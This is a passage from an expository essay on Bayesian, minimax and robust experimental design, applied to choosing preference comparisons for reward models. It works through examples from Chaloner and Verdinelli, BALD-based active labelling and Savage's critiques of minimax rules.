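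$$\mathrm{EIG}=\tfrac12\log\det\big(\sigma^2R^{-1}\big)-\tfrac12\log\det\big(\sigma^2(nM+R)^{-1}\big)=\tfrac12\log\frac{\det(nM+R)}{\det R}.$$

The design does not affect $R$, so the experimenter maximises $\det(nM+R)$, a criterion called Bayesian D-optimality. Chaloner and Verdinelli point out that the algebra is the same as in the classical problem of adding observations to a completed experiment. The prior therefore plays the same role in the design as a set of imaginary earlier observations.

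When $n$ is large or $R$ is close to zero, $nM$ dominates and the design approaches the D-optimal one from Kiefer's theory. Chaloner and Verdinelli conclude that in a linear model, an experimenter with a noninformative prior gains nothing from Bayesian design. The posterior covariance also doesn't depend on $y$, so when the error variance is known, choosing observations one at a time has no benefit.

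Kiefer's worst-case criteria fit less well into Lindley's scheme. Replacing $nM$ with $nM+R$ gives Bayesian versions of E- and G-optimality, but Chaloner and Verdinelli find no utility function whose expected value either criterion maximises. Someone who wants to limit the largest prediction variance for its own sake is therefore not following Lindley's theory, although the resulting design may also be D-optimal.

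### Twenty observations in two directions

Suppose a team wants to estimate how much raters value brevity and how much they value accuracy. Each observation is a numerical rating, with an error variance of 1, that gives information about only one of the two. The team can collect twenty observations. Its prior carries as much information as ten observations about brevity and none about accuracy.

With $n_1$ observations on brevity and $n_2$ on accuracy, the team maximises $(n_1+10)\,n_2$. The two factors add up to 30, so their product is largest when both equal 15. The Bayesian design therefore has 5 observations on brevity and 15 on accuracy. Without the prior, the team would maximise $n_1n_2$ and choose 10 of each. A flat prior makes the information gain infinite, but the determinant still ranks the designs. The first three rows below assume that the team also uses its prior in the analysis.

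| | 5 on brevity, 15 on accuracy | 10 on each |
|---|---|---|
| $\det(nM+R)$ | 225 | 200 |
| Posterior variance, brevity | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Posterior variance, accuracy | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| Standard error for brevity from the data alone | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Suppose that the truth about brevity lies three prior standard deviations from the prior mean. The prior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10}=0.32$, so the prior mean is wrong by 0.95. The posterior mean gives the prior a weight of 10 out of 15, which leaves an average error of 0.63. The posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{15}=0.26$, so this error is about 2.4 posterior standard deviations, and the team's 95% interval contains the truth only about 20% of the time. With the even split, the average error would be 0.47, or 2.1 posterior standard deviations, and the interval would contain the truth about 41% of the time.

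The calculation is correct, but a Bayesian interval guarantees coverage only on average over the prior. If we drew many true values from the prior and computed an interval for each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The Bayesian split also makes the mistake harder to notice. The average of five ratings will typically be 0.95 from the prior mean, but even when its prior is right, the team expects a gap with a standard deviation of 0.55. A gap of 1.7 standard deviations would not alarm many people, and with ten ratings it would be 2.1. If the prior for brevity were worth twenty observations or more, the Bayesian design would allocate no ratings to brevity, so no result could contradict that prior.

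Chaloner and Verdinelli find the same behaviour in experiments that compare new treatments with a control. If the experimenter already knows enough about the control, the optimal design may leave it out. They concede that some would say "this is not even an experiment", but argue that Bayesian design is most useful when prior information is precise or the sample is small, provided the prior information is accurate.

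One remedy is more data, which will eventually overwhelm any prior that gives some weight to the truth. With 2,000 observations, the Bayesian design splits them 995 and 1,005, and the same wrong prior moves the estimate by only 0.3 posterior standard deviations.

The other remedy is to use the prior to choose the design but leave it out of the analysis. In the twenty-observation example, the brevity estimate from five ratings alone has a typical error of 0.45, whatever the true value is. With the prior included, the typical error is 0.26 averaged over true values drawn from the prior, but 0.65 if the true value is three prior standard deviations from the prior mean. The two analyses are equally accurate when that distance is exactly two prior standard deviations. Leaving out the prior therefore limits the error when the true value is far from the prior mean, but it cannot recover the five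 brevity ratings that the team gave up when it trusted the prior to choose the design.

### A prior from fifty-four experiments

For logistic models such as Bradley-Terry, whose information matrix $I(\theta,\xi)$ depends on the unknown parameter, a standard Bayesian approach averages the criterion over the prior:

$$\max_\xi\int\log\det\big(n\,I(\theta,\xi)\big)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Chernoff's locally optimal design is the special case in which the prior puts all its weight on one guess of $\theta$. Making the prior vague doesn't remove its influence, as it would in the linear model, because the design still depends on which values of $\theta$ the average includes.

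Chaloner and Verdinelli work through an example from a University of Minnesota laboratory that tested the potency of drug batches. The laboratory ran 54 similar experiments on one drug, usually with six equally spaced doses from 2.5 to 5.0 and ten mice per dose. After a week it counted the survivors and used logistic regression to estimate the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals.

The 54 estimates of the LD50 ranged from 3.2 to 4.2. Chaloner and Verdinelli used them to build a bell-shaped prior on that interval, with a similar prior for the slope of the curve. They also tried a uniform prior over the same ranges, which might better represent what the laboratory knew before it started. The table gives the expected posterior variance of the LD50 as a multiple of the best achievable value.

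| Equally spaced doses, equal numbers of mice | Bell-shaped prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Six doses, 2.5 to 5.0 (the laboratory's design) | 1.52 | 1.13 |
| Five doses, 2.5 to 4.5 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| Four doses, 3.0 to 4.5 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

Under the bell-shaped prior, an optimal design would have needed about 40 mice to match the precision the laboratory got from 60. Under the uniform prior, it would have needed about 53. The two priors cover the same values and differ only in how much weight they give the middle, but the choice between them affects whether the laboratory's design counts as wasteful and which simple design is best.

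The bell-shaped prior is unusually well founded because it comes from dozens of experiments on the same drug with the same method. Few teams training reward models have anything comparable for a new kind of prompt. The benefit is still hypothetical, since Chaloner and Verdinelli built the prior after the experiments were over. When they wrote their review, they knew of only one real experiment formally designed with Bayesian methods before it was run.

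In this example, a wider prior also led to a design with more doses. The locally optimal design uses only two, while the optimal design uses four under the bell-shaped prior and five under the uniform one. With more than two doses, an experimenter can check whether the logistic curve fits at all.

### Selecting comparisons for labellers

Developers who apply Lindley's idea to preference data want to know which pairs of responses to send to labellers next. Calculating the entropy of a posterior over millions of network weights is impractical, but information gain is symmetric: what the label reveals about $\theta$ equals what $\theta$ reveals about the label. The gain from labelling a pair $x$, given the data $D$ so far, is therefore

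$$H\big[p(y\mid x,D)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\,H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big].$$

Both terms are easy to calculate because they concern a label with only two possible values. In machine learning, this score is called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

The subtraction separates uncertainty about the reward model from noise in the label. Suppose the first response has a predicted 50% chance of winning in each of two pairs. For one pair, every plausible reward model predicts 50%, so the label can't distinguish between them and the gain is zero. For the other pair, half of the plausible models predict 90% and half predict 10%. The gain is then 0.53 bits, because the label helps to decide which half is right.

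Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested the approach on human comparisons of summaries. They trained several small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model and used disagreement among these networks in place of the posterior. The method started with one labelled batch from a pool of 92,858 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then repeatedly chose a new batch, revealed its human labels, and retrained the networks from scratch.

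Gleave and Irving had earlier found that BALD was no better than random selection. Melo and colleagues attribute this partly to poor uncertainty estimates and partly to selecting pairs in batches. Labelling happens in parallel, so a developer has to score the whole batch before any labels arrive. If one pair has a high score, near-copies of it do too, and the batch fills with redundant comparisons. Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts whose internal representations in the language model are far from those of prompts already chosen.

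BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out preferences on Reddit posts equally well, and about 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the pool. These figures exclude a validation set of 33,083 labelled comparisons that the method used to decide when to stop training. The test also did not measure the behaviour of a language model trained on the result.

The effective prior in this procedure comes from the frozen features, the shape of the small networks and the way they are trained, rather than from a considered prior that someone has written down about what labellers value. It is hard to say what it would mean for such a prior to be three standard deviations off, let alone to check. Liu and colleagues note the related problem that researchers have not fully studied the quality of the local approximations needed to apply classical criteria to deep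 reward models.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports that uncertainty-based selection beat standard RLHF on a small language model, with training sets of 1,400 and 3,500 comparisons. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and that each cycle took about 20 times as long. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on labels from AI judges, using online direct preference optimisation, which updates the language model on fresh comparisons without a separate reward model.

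That negative result is limited evidence about Lindley's criterion, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which picks prompts with varied responses and then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. Labels on such pairs usually carry little information, so BALD would tend to avoid them. Still, they suggest that random pairs may be good enough if responses sampled from the current model are already varied and relevant, and this explanation could apply to any selection rule.

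### Sensitivity to the prior

A wrong prior can harm both the choice of data and the analysis. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, call these two roles the prior's "two lives" and study them in psychology experiments in which each question depends on the participant's earlier answers. The prior is accurate if it matches how the trait being measured varies across the population. If it doesn't, the calculated information gain no longer measures how quickly, on average, the answers will lead to the truth.

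In their simulations, the effect of a misleading prior depended on the goal. Adaptive design still did better than other designs at estimating a participant's parameters within a known model. But when the goal was to decide which of several models describes the participant, a misleading prior could favour the wrong model, and adaptive design made this worse. A model's predictions in such a comparison are averages over the prior for its parameters, so a bad prior can make the right model look wrong.

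A team building a reward model can tolerate a rough prior if it knows which features matter and needs only their weights. But finding out whether labellers reward accuracy or merely confident wording means choosing between models, and a poor prior could then lead the team to collect comparisons that strengthen the wrong conclusion.

The standard way to address worries about the prior is to repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors and see whether the design changes, as in the drug example. This is good practice, but even a small change in the prior can matter. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) cites a result that two priors can be close in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions, and still lead to diverging posteriors from the same observations. Its method therefore chooses a design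 for a whole set of priors around a reference prior.

### Rare disasters in an average

A prior's low weight on an unlikely case matters most when that case would be a disaster. Suppose one labelling plan has a loss of 1 in ordinary circumstances but 50 if labellers have an unusual blind spot, while a more cautious plan has a loss of 1.5 in either case. A Bayesian who gives the blind spot a probability of 0.5% calculates an average loss of about 1.25 for the riskier plan and prefers it. At 2%, the average is 1.98, and the Bayesian prefers the cautious plan.

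Lindley's framework can accommodate this objection because the designer chooses the utility. If the blind spot would be a catastrophe, its loss should be 5,000 rather than 50, and the riskier plan would then be the worse choice at any probability above about 0.01%. On this view, the fault lies with people who leave disasters out of the utility. Expected information gain leaves them out, since it values a bit of information about tone as highly as a bit about dangerous advice.

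The reply is correct, but it relies heavily on the prior. The decision now depends on whether a probability is closer to one in 5,000 or one in 50,000, and a team will rarely have data that could distinguish the two. A worst-case designer does not need that number, but still has to decide whether to include the blind spot in the set of possibilities.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive a criterion that penalises variability. They let an opponent distort both the prior and the model of the data within a limited distance and choose the design with the best worst-case information gain. A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 expresses trust in the original assumptions. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, their criterion is approximately

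$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)-\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\Big[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid y,\xi)}{p(\theta)}\Big].$$

A design that usually yields a lot of information but sometimes very little now scores lower than its average suggests. However, the variance is in the amount of information, not in the harm mistakes cause, so a team worried about dangerous advice would still have to include that concern in the utility.

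Averages across training runs can also be misleading. In one experiment by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks when trained on random pairs, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs. Only some of the runs had collapsed. With active selection, the average change was close to zero and the standard deviation was 0.4. The benefit of active selection here was fewer collapsed runs, which a comparison of average win rates would not have shown. The gaps were far smaller for the stronger models.

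### Adaptive selection under a wrong model

Bayesian analysis has an advantage when a team uses earlier labels to choose comparisons, because Bayes's rule still applies as written, while the proof by Zhu and colleagues does not. As long as the choice of the next pair depends only on what the team has already seen, that choice gives no further information about $\theta$ and cancels out of the posterior.

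This holds only if the assumed model is correct. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) note in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that the modeller relies on the model twice, to design the experiment and to draw inferences from it. A wrong model can lead the team to choose the wrong comparisons and then misinterpret the labels.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated preferences. The simulated people accepted or declined gambles from a set of 200, and the analysis assumed that they maximise expected utility. When this assumption was correct, adaptive selection learned to predict their choices faster than random selection. The researchers then simulated people who follow cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account of how people treat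 risks and losses. Across 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 steps each, adaptive selection led to systematically worse predictions than random selection.

The harm was smaller when the model assumed more noise in the choices than there was. Each answer then counts as weaker evidence, which limits confidence in a wrong account but also slows learning when the model is right. In a parallel experiment with linear regression, the harm occurred even though the design did not depend on the responses. It came from the placement of the observations, because an efficient design concentrates them in a few places that don't represent the cases the model will face later.

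*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) finds that making the selected data more representative helps but is not enough on its own. The paper splits prediction error into the misfit of the best available model, the error in estimating that model, and a term for whether these two errors reinforce or offset each other. A selection rule that accounted for all three beat both random selection and standard Bayesian design in three simulated problems where the model was wrong. In two of them, it chose the least representative data of any method.

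Other recent work changes the analysis as well as the design. Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood in Bayes's rule with a loss function that gives less weight to suspicious observations. Their method performed about as well as standard Bayesian design when the model was right and tended to do better when the data contained outliers or the assumed noise was wrong. Abdulsamad and colleagues raise the likelihood to the power $\alpha$, so that each observation counts for a fraction of its usual weight.

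The figures from Abdulsamad and colleagues show how much the design and the analysis each contribute. In both of their test problems, the real data were noisier than the model assumed. The table gives the typical error of the estimate.

| | Random design, full weight on data | Optimal design, full weight | Optimal design, best $\alpha$ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
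| Comparison of two success rates | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.071 |

In the regression problem, nearly all of the improvement came from the design. The comparison of success rates is closer to preference data because each observation is a yes or a no. There, optimising the design brought almost no improvement unless the analysis also gave the data less than full weight. When the analysis gave the data full weight, the posteriors were clearly overconfident in both problems.

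The best $\alpha$ was 0.06 in one problem and 0.12 in the other, and the researchers could identify it only because they knew the truth in their simulations. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a subjective choice, much like the prior, which the experimenter has to make before seeing any data. If $\alpha$ is too close to 1, the overconfidence remains. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the guaranteed information gain of every design falls to zero, and the criterion no longer favors any experiment over another.

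## The charge of pessimism and the compromises between the traditions

An experimenter who distrusts both the prior and the model can plan for the worst case, but statisticians have never agreed on why anyone should. Wald published no argument for the minimax rule. According to *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), Wald said only that it might appeal to some people. Leonard Savage, an American statistician and leading advocate of subjective probability, gave the rule a qualified defence in the book's first edition in 1954, but his preface to the second edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. In a 1951 lecture, the basis for *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), I. J. Good had discussed how Wald's theory relates to rational behaviour.

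Critics mainly object that the rule treats nature as an opponent and ignores what people already know. They also point out that its answers change with the loss function and the set of possibilities.

### Ladders, forecasts and regret

Savage imagines someone with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one means losing 1 unit of utility. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it is defective. An owner who follows the rule of minimizing the largest possible loss throws it away. That may be sensible, but suppose the owner can first run a free test that is right 99% of the time. Any plan that sometimes leads to using the ladder has an expected loss above 1 if the ladder is defective, so the owner throws it away whatever the test shows. Savage calls the rule in this form "utterly untenable for statistics".

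A second example, which Savage takes from Hodges and Lehmann, translates directly to preference data. A team has to state a probability $q$ that its new model will win the next comparison. It pays a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the model wins and $q^2$ if it loses. When the true win rate is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

When $p=\tfrac12$, every forecast has a penalty of at least $\tfrac14$, and a forecast of 50% has a penalty of exactly $\tfrac14$ for every $p$. The minimax forecast is therefore 50%, even if the new model has won 95 of the last 100 comparisons.

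Savage's remedy is to compare each act $a$ with the best act available in the same circumstances. If $u(a,\theta)$ is the utility of the act when the truth is $\theta$, the quantity to keep small is

$$L(a,\theta)=\max_{a'}u(a',\theta)-u(a,\theta).$$

Savage called this the loss, but most later writers call it regret. The reward lost by acting on a learned reward is one example. In the forecasting problem, regret leaves out the unavoidable term $p(1-p)$, so only the squared error remains. The earlier comparisons then affect the forecast. In the ladder problem, the regret is 9 for using a defective ladder and 2 for discarding a sound one. An owner who minimises the largest expected regret discards the ladder if the test finds a defect and uses it 97% of the time if the test finds none.

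Minimax regret can still disregard what people know. Savage considers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. The largest regret is one stake whether one takes the bet or declines it, but tossing a coin to decide reduces the largest expected regret to half a stake. The rule therefore favours the coin, although Savage expected any reader in 1954 to see that the bet was bad. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) also constructs a problem in which minimax regret is "ultrapessimistic" in Savage's sense and the original minimax rule is not.

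Savage reports a different objection from Herman Chernoff, that an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. The utilities below are for three imaginary labelling plans, and a team has to pick one of them.

| Plan | Labellers are reliable | Labellers share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 9 |

If only A and B are available, the largest regret is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the team picks A. Adding C raises the best possible result with a blind spot from 4 to 9. The largest regrets are now 7 for A, 5 for B and 8 for C, so the team switches to B. The original minimax rule does not have this problem, since B has the best worst-case result in both cases. Savage accepts that minimax regret cannot be a rule for finding the best act and defends it only as a rule of thumb.

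### A win rate from 100 comparisons

Squared error avoids the trap in the forecasting example, but a minimax estimate under squared error can still be a poor choice. Suppose a new model wins $x$ of 100 independent comparisons with an old one, and the team wants to estimate the win rate $p$. The obvious estimate is the observed proportion. The minimax estimate moves it towards one half:

$$\hat p_{\text{obs}}=\frac{x}{100},\qquad \hat p_{\text{mm}}=\frac{x+5}{110}.$$

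The observed proportion is right on average, so its risk is just its variance, $p(1-p)/100$. The risk of the minimax estimate is a variance plus a squared bias:

$$\frac{100\,p(1-p)+(5-10p)^2}{110^2}=\frac{25}{12{,}100}\approx0.00207.$$

All the terms containing $p$ cancel, which makes the risk the same for every win rate.

| True win rate | Risk of observed proportion | Risk of minimax estimate |
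|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.80 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.95 | 0.00048 | 0.00207 |
| 0.99 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The observed proportion has lower risk than the minimax estimate when $p$ is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. The minimax estimate's risk is more than four times as high at $p=0.95$ and about 21 times as high at $p=0.99$. It reduces risk by at most 17%, at $p=0.5$. If the new model wins 95 of the 100 comparisons, the minimax estimate of its win rate is 90.9%, which raises the estimated loss rate from 5% to 9.1%.

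The case for the minimax estimator gets weaker as the sample grows. Savage gives the example of a sample of 100,000, where the observed proportion has a risk only 0.64% higher than the minimax estimator's at $p=0.5$ and a lower risk once $p$ is 0.04 away from one half. He thinks a person with good judgement would ordinarily prefer the observed proportion here, because people rarely think it likely enough that $p$ is so close to one half.

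For the 100 comparisons, the observed proportion has a lower average risk than the minimax estimate if the prior average of $p(1-p)$ is below 0.207. This happens when the root-mean-square distance of $p$ from one half is more than 0.21. If a team regards all win rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, this distance is 0.29, so the team should use the observed proportion.

### The prior behind the minimax estimate

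The minimax estimate is itself a Bayesian estimate. A Beta$(a,b)$ prior has a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, and after $x$ wins in $n$ comparisons its posterior mean is

$$\frac{x+a}{n+a+b}.$$

With $a=b=5$ and $n=100$, this is $(x+5)/110$. A team that uses the minimax estimate therefore acts as if it had already seen ten comparisons and the new model had won five of them.

The prior also explains why the estimate is minimax. An estimator's largest risk is at least its average risk under Beta(5, 5), and the Bayes estimator has the lowest average risk under that prior, 0.00207. So no estimator can have a largest risk below 0.00207. Beta(5, 5) is a least favourable prior, meaning that no other prior gives the best estimator a higher average risk. This is because the team could use $(x+5)/110$ under any prior and have a risk of 0.00207.

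As an opinion about win rates, Beta(5, 5) is rather strong. It gives a probability of less than one in a thousand that the new model wins more than 90% of comparisons, a strange belief when comparing a current model with a much weaker one. The prior also gets stronger as the number of comparisons grows, although a larger labelling budget is no reason to hold a firmer opinion of a model. For $n$ comparisons, the least favourable prior in this family is Beta$(\sqrt n/2,\sqrt n/2)$, so a team that buys 10,000 labels instead of 100 acts as if it had already seen a hundred comparisons, half of them wins.

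The minimax estimate also depends on the loss function and the parameter class, so two teams with the same 100 labels can both choose the estimate with the best worst case and report different win rates. If a team divides the squared error by $p(1-p)$, so that an error of one percentage point matters more when $p$ is near 0 or 1, the observed proportion has a constant risk of 0.01 and becomes the minimax estimate, and the least favourable prior is uniform. If the team keeps the ordinary squared error but is certain that $p$ is at least 0.8, the observed proportion has a largest risk of only 0.0016, and $(x+5)/110$ is no longer minimax.

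Berger (2025) makes the strong claim that "optimal frequentist procedures must be Bayesian." *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems* (Delatte, 2026) sets out when this holds for minimax rules. Textbook theorems typically require a continuous loss and a parameter set that is finite or compact (for ordinary vectors, closed and bounded). The best worst-case risk then equals the highest Bayes risk that any prior can produce, and some prior attains it. Every minimax rule is a Bayes rule for that prior.

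A Bayes rule for the least favourable prior is not always minimax. In Savage's bet, that prior gives each outcome a probability of one half. Taking the bet, declining it, and tossing a coin to decide then all have the same expected regret, so all three are Bayes rules, but only the coin toss is minimax.

A least favourable prior may also not exist. One example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from a single observation, when the mean could be any number. Using the observation as the estimate has a risk of 1 whatever the mean is, and is minimax. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, the Bayes risk is $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. This is 0.99 when $\tau^2=100$ and approaches 1 as the prior spreads out, but never reaches it. Delatte notes that no prior of any shape is least favourable in this problem. The minimax estimate is only a limit of Bayesian estimates,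 so the charge of a hidden prior is weaker here.

Theorems about reward models usually limit the length of the weight vector, which makes a least favourable prior easier to find. But only minimax procedures, which make the largest risk as small as possible, correspond to such a prior. Zhu and colleagues' bound is for maximum likelihood, which need not be minimax, so it gives no reason to think that a team using maximum likelihood has adopted a least favourable prior.

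### What a bound offers a sceptic

*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* answers the complaint about hostile nature by describing "Nature" as a device for expressing the decision maker's attitude to risk. Someone who locks a door doesn't have to believe a burglar is outside. This answers the literal complaint, but it doesn't justify so much caution when it requires large sacrifices, as it does for a win rate near 95%.

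Savage's own defence is more practical. He imagines choosing a minimax act when an acquaintance recommends another on a broker's tip. Savage can answer that his greatest possible loss has a known limit, while the acquaintance's might be many times larger. He finds this convincing when the limit is small, and thinks that cheap observations often make it small. With 100 comparisons, the minimax estimate has a typical error of 4.5 percentage points whatever the true win rate, which may be good enough.

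Such a bound is also easier to defend to other people. *A Note on Metastatistics* objects that the Bayesian theory has no formalism for communicating the reasons for an opinion to someone else. A developer might report a low average error under its own prior, but a regulator with a different prior has no reason to accept that average. To accept a worst-case bound, the regulator only has to accept that the comparisons were independent and had the same win probability, because the bound holds whatever that probability is.

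The observed proportion shares this advantage because it also has a worst-case bound, 0.0025, which is 21% higher than the minimax estimate's. A team can give a sceptic that bound without defending a prior, and still have a much smaller error if the win rate turns out to be high. I think the observed proportion is the better choice in most comparisons of models.

An argument by Savage and Dennis Lindley, which Savage explains in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), also applies to this choice. Suppose a test can make two errors, deploying a worse model or rejecting a better one. Someone who is indifferent between a test with error rates of 2% and 10%, respectively, and a test with rates of 10% and 2% should not mind tossing a coin to choose between them, which gives a 6% chance of each error. Anyone with consistent preferences must therefore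 trade one error rate for the other at a constant rate. That rate, together with the losses from the two errors, implies a prior.

Someone who looks only at the larger error rate violates this. Each test alone scores 10% and the coin toss scores 6%, so this person strictly prefers the toss, even though it always ends in a test that scores 10%. Egon Pearson objected that people may find it hard to state their rate of exchange. Savage replied that any decision implies one, and that it often needs to be right only to within a factor of 5, 10 or even 100.

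Lindley also challenged the statisticians present to say whether the rule for stopping an experiment should affect the estimate. Risk averages over all the data that might have arisen, so it depends on whether a team planned 100 comparisons or kept going until its new model was ahead, while a Bayesian posterior depends only on the labels that arrived. Peter Armitage thought this counted against Bayesian methods, because an experimenter who stops at a convenient moment can mislead people. Savage answered that, averaged over the prior, the chance of raising the odds of a false hypothesis tenfold is at most one in ten, whatever the stopping rule. That protects a team whose prior is reasonable, but a regulator who does not share the prior would still want to know the stopping rule.

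### Sets of priors

A team that cannot defend a single prior may still be able to rule out many. It can state a set $\Gamma$ of priors that it considers reasonable and choose the procedure whose largest average risk over the set is smallest:

$$\min_s\ \max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\int R(s,\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This is the Bayes rule if $\Gamma$ contains only one prior, and the minimax rule if $\Gamma$ contains every prior that puts probability 1 on a single $\theta$.

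For the 100 comparisons, suppose the team is confident that win rates in similar tests average 90%, but has no view on how much they vary. Then $\Gamma$ contains every prior with a mean of 0.9, and the best estimate is $(x+9)/110$. Its risk is

$$\frac{81-80p}{12{,}100}.$$

This risk is linear in $p$, so its average depends only on the mean of the prior, and it is 0.00074 for every prior in the set. The estimate is also the Bayes estimate for Beta(9, 1), which belongs to the set, so no other estimator can have a lower maximum average risk over the set. This guaranteed average is slightly more than a third of the minimax risk, and the team had to specify only the prior mean to get it.

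If the true win rate is 0.5, however, the risk is 0.0034, which is 64% higher than the minimax estimate's. The bound of 0.00074 applies to an average over tests like this one, and a sceptic who doubts the 90% has no reason to accept that bound.

The priors in the set can also belong to different people. Savage describes Peter and Paul, who have to bet together on which side won a vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul that 55% voted against. If they can look at 1,001 randomly chosen ballots, they can agree beforehand to bet on the side with the majority in the sample, because each thinks the probability of losing is only about 0.0008. They can agree on this even though the ballots will not change either man's mind. Savage's rule for such groups minimises the largest regret that any member expects. He calls it "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence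 whether one member holds it or fifty do. He also notes that members could gain by misstating their beliefs.

With sets of priors, new information can widen the range of probabilities a team has to consider. Suppose a team knows that response A wins half of all comparisons and that half the labellers are native speakers of the language, but not how the two facts are related. Before learning who the next labeller is, the team gives A a 50% chance. After learning that the labeller is a native speaker, it has to allow any probability from 0 to 1, because A might win every comparison with one group and none with the other. *When Ignorance is Bliss* finds that, under some assumptions, ignoring the information compares favourably with updating sets of probabilities in this way. This result is awkward for a method meant to improve on the minimax rule, which Savage had criticised because it could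 lead people to ignore relevant evidence.

### Robust designs

Designers can use a set of priors to decide which labels to collect. The lopsided twelve-label design for responses A, B and C has a lower average variance than the even one if the probability that A and B are the contenders is above about 87%. A team that puts this probability between 90% and 97% can therefore choose the lopsided design without settling on an exact figure. If its range is 80% to 97%, the even design has the lower average variance under the worst prior in the set.

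Protecting against a doubtful prior can sacrifice little efficiency. If the twenty ratings are split into 8 on brevity and 12 on accuracy, the design achieves 96% of the highest possible determinant whether the prior about brevity is worth ten observations or none. The Bayesian split of 5 and 15 achieves only 75% if the prior is worth none.

Dette and colleagues connect Bayesian and maximin designs with a single number, $q$. If $e(\xi,\theta)$ is the efficiency of a design $\xi$ when the truth is $\theta$, the designer maximises

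$$\Big[\int e(\xi,\theta)^q\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta\Big]^{1/q},\qquad q<0.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes a geometric mean over the prior. As $q$ goes to $-\infty$, it becomes the lowest efficiency over all values of $\theta$ that the prior allows.

Suppose the team is again choosing between comparing a new response with a single reference at 0 and splitting the labels between references at −2 and 2. It thinks the new response has a 90% chance of having reward $\theta=0$ and a 10% chance of having reward $\theta=3$. The table gives each design's average efficiency for different values of $q$.

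| $q$ | Single reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 84% | 42% |
| −2 | 50% | 42% |
| −3 | 38% | 42% |
| Approaching $-\infty$ | 18% | 41% |

The team's beliefs are the same in every row, but its choice changes between $q=-2$ and $q=-3$. Dette and colleagues introduce this family mainly to calculate maximin designs, and they prove that the limiting design does not depend on how the prior distributes its weight, as long as it covers the whole range. A team that stops at a moderate $q$ has to justify both the prior and $q$. At the limit it has to justify only the range of rewards and the logistic model used to calculate every efficiency in the table.

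## When the assumed model is wrong

Designers who use minimax methods, Bayesian methods or something in between all calculate variances within a model they assume is true. They may be unsure of its parameters, but they keep its form fixed, whether that is a straight line, a logistic curve or a list of features. George Box objected to this for decades, and his objection applies to a worst case over parameters as much as to an average over them.

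Suppose a team wants to know how raters' scores depend on response length. It codes length as $x$, from −1 for the shortest responses to 1 for the longest, and can collect 120 numerical ratings with a noise standard deviation of 1. The team fits a straight line, but raters mildly prefer medium lengths, so the true score contains an extra term, $-0.5x^2$.

If the line were correct, the D- and G-optimal design would put 60 ratings at each end and none in the middle. A Bayesian with independent normal priors for the intercept and the slope would choose the same design, because ratings far from the centre give the most information about the slope.

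### Variance and bias

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, start from the principle that the assumed model is always somewhat wrong. They judge a design by the squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one, averaged over the region of interest. Part of this distance is variance error, which comes from noise in the observations. The rest is bias error, which would remain even without noise because no member of the fitted family matches the truth.

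For a straight line fitted to a curve with quadratic coefficient $\beta$, both parts have simple formulas. Let the design be symmetric about zero, and let $m$ be its second moment, the average of $x^2$ over the observations. The quadratic term changes the average observation by $\beta m$, and least squares adds this amount to the intercept. At $x$, the fitted line is therefore off by $\beta(m-x^2)$ on average, and its variance is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+x^2/m)$. Between −1 and 1, $x^2$ averages 1/3 and $x^4$ averages 1/5, so the average squared error is

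$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac{1}{3m}\Big)+\beta^2\Big(m^2-\frac{2m}{3}+\frac15\Big).$$

The variance factor is smallest at the largest $m$ in the interval, $m=1$, and the bias factor is smallest at $m=1/3$.

| | 60 ratings at each end ($m=1$) | 20 at each end, 80 in the middle ($m=1/3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance factor | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Bias factor | 0.533 | 0.089 |
| Average variance | 0.011 | 0.017 |
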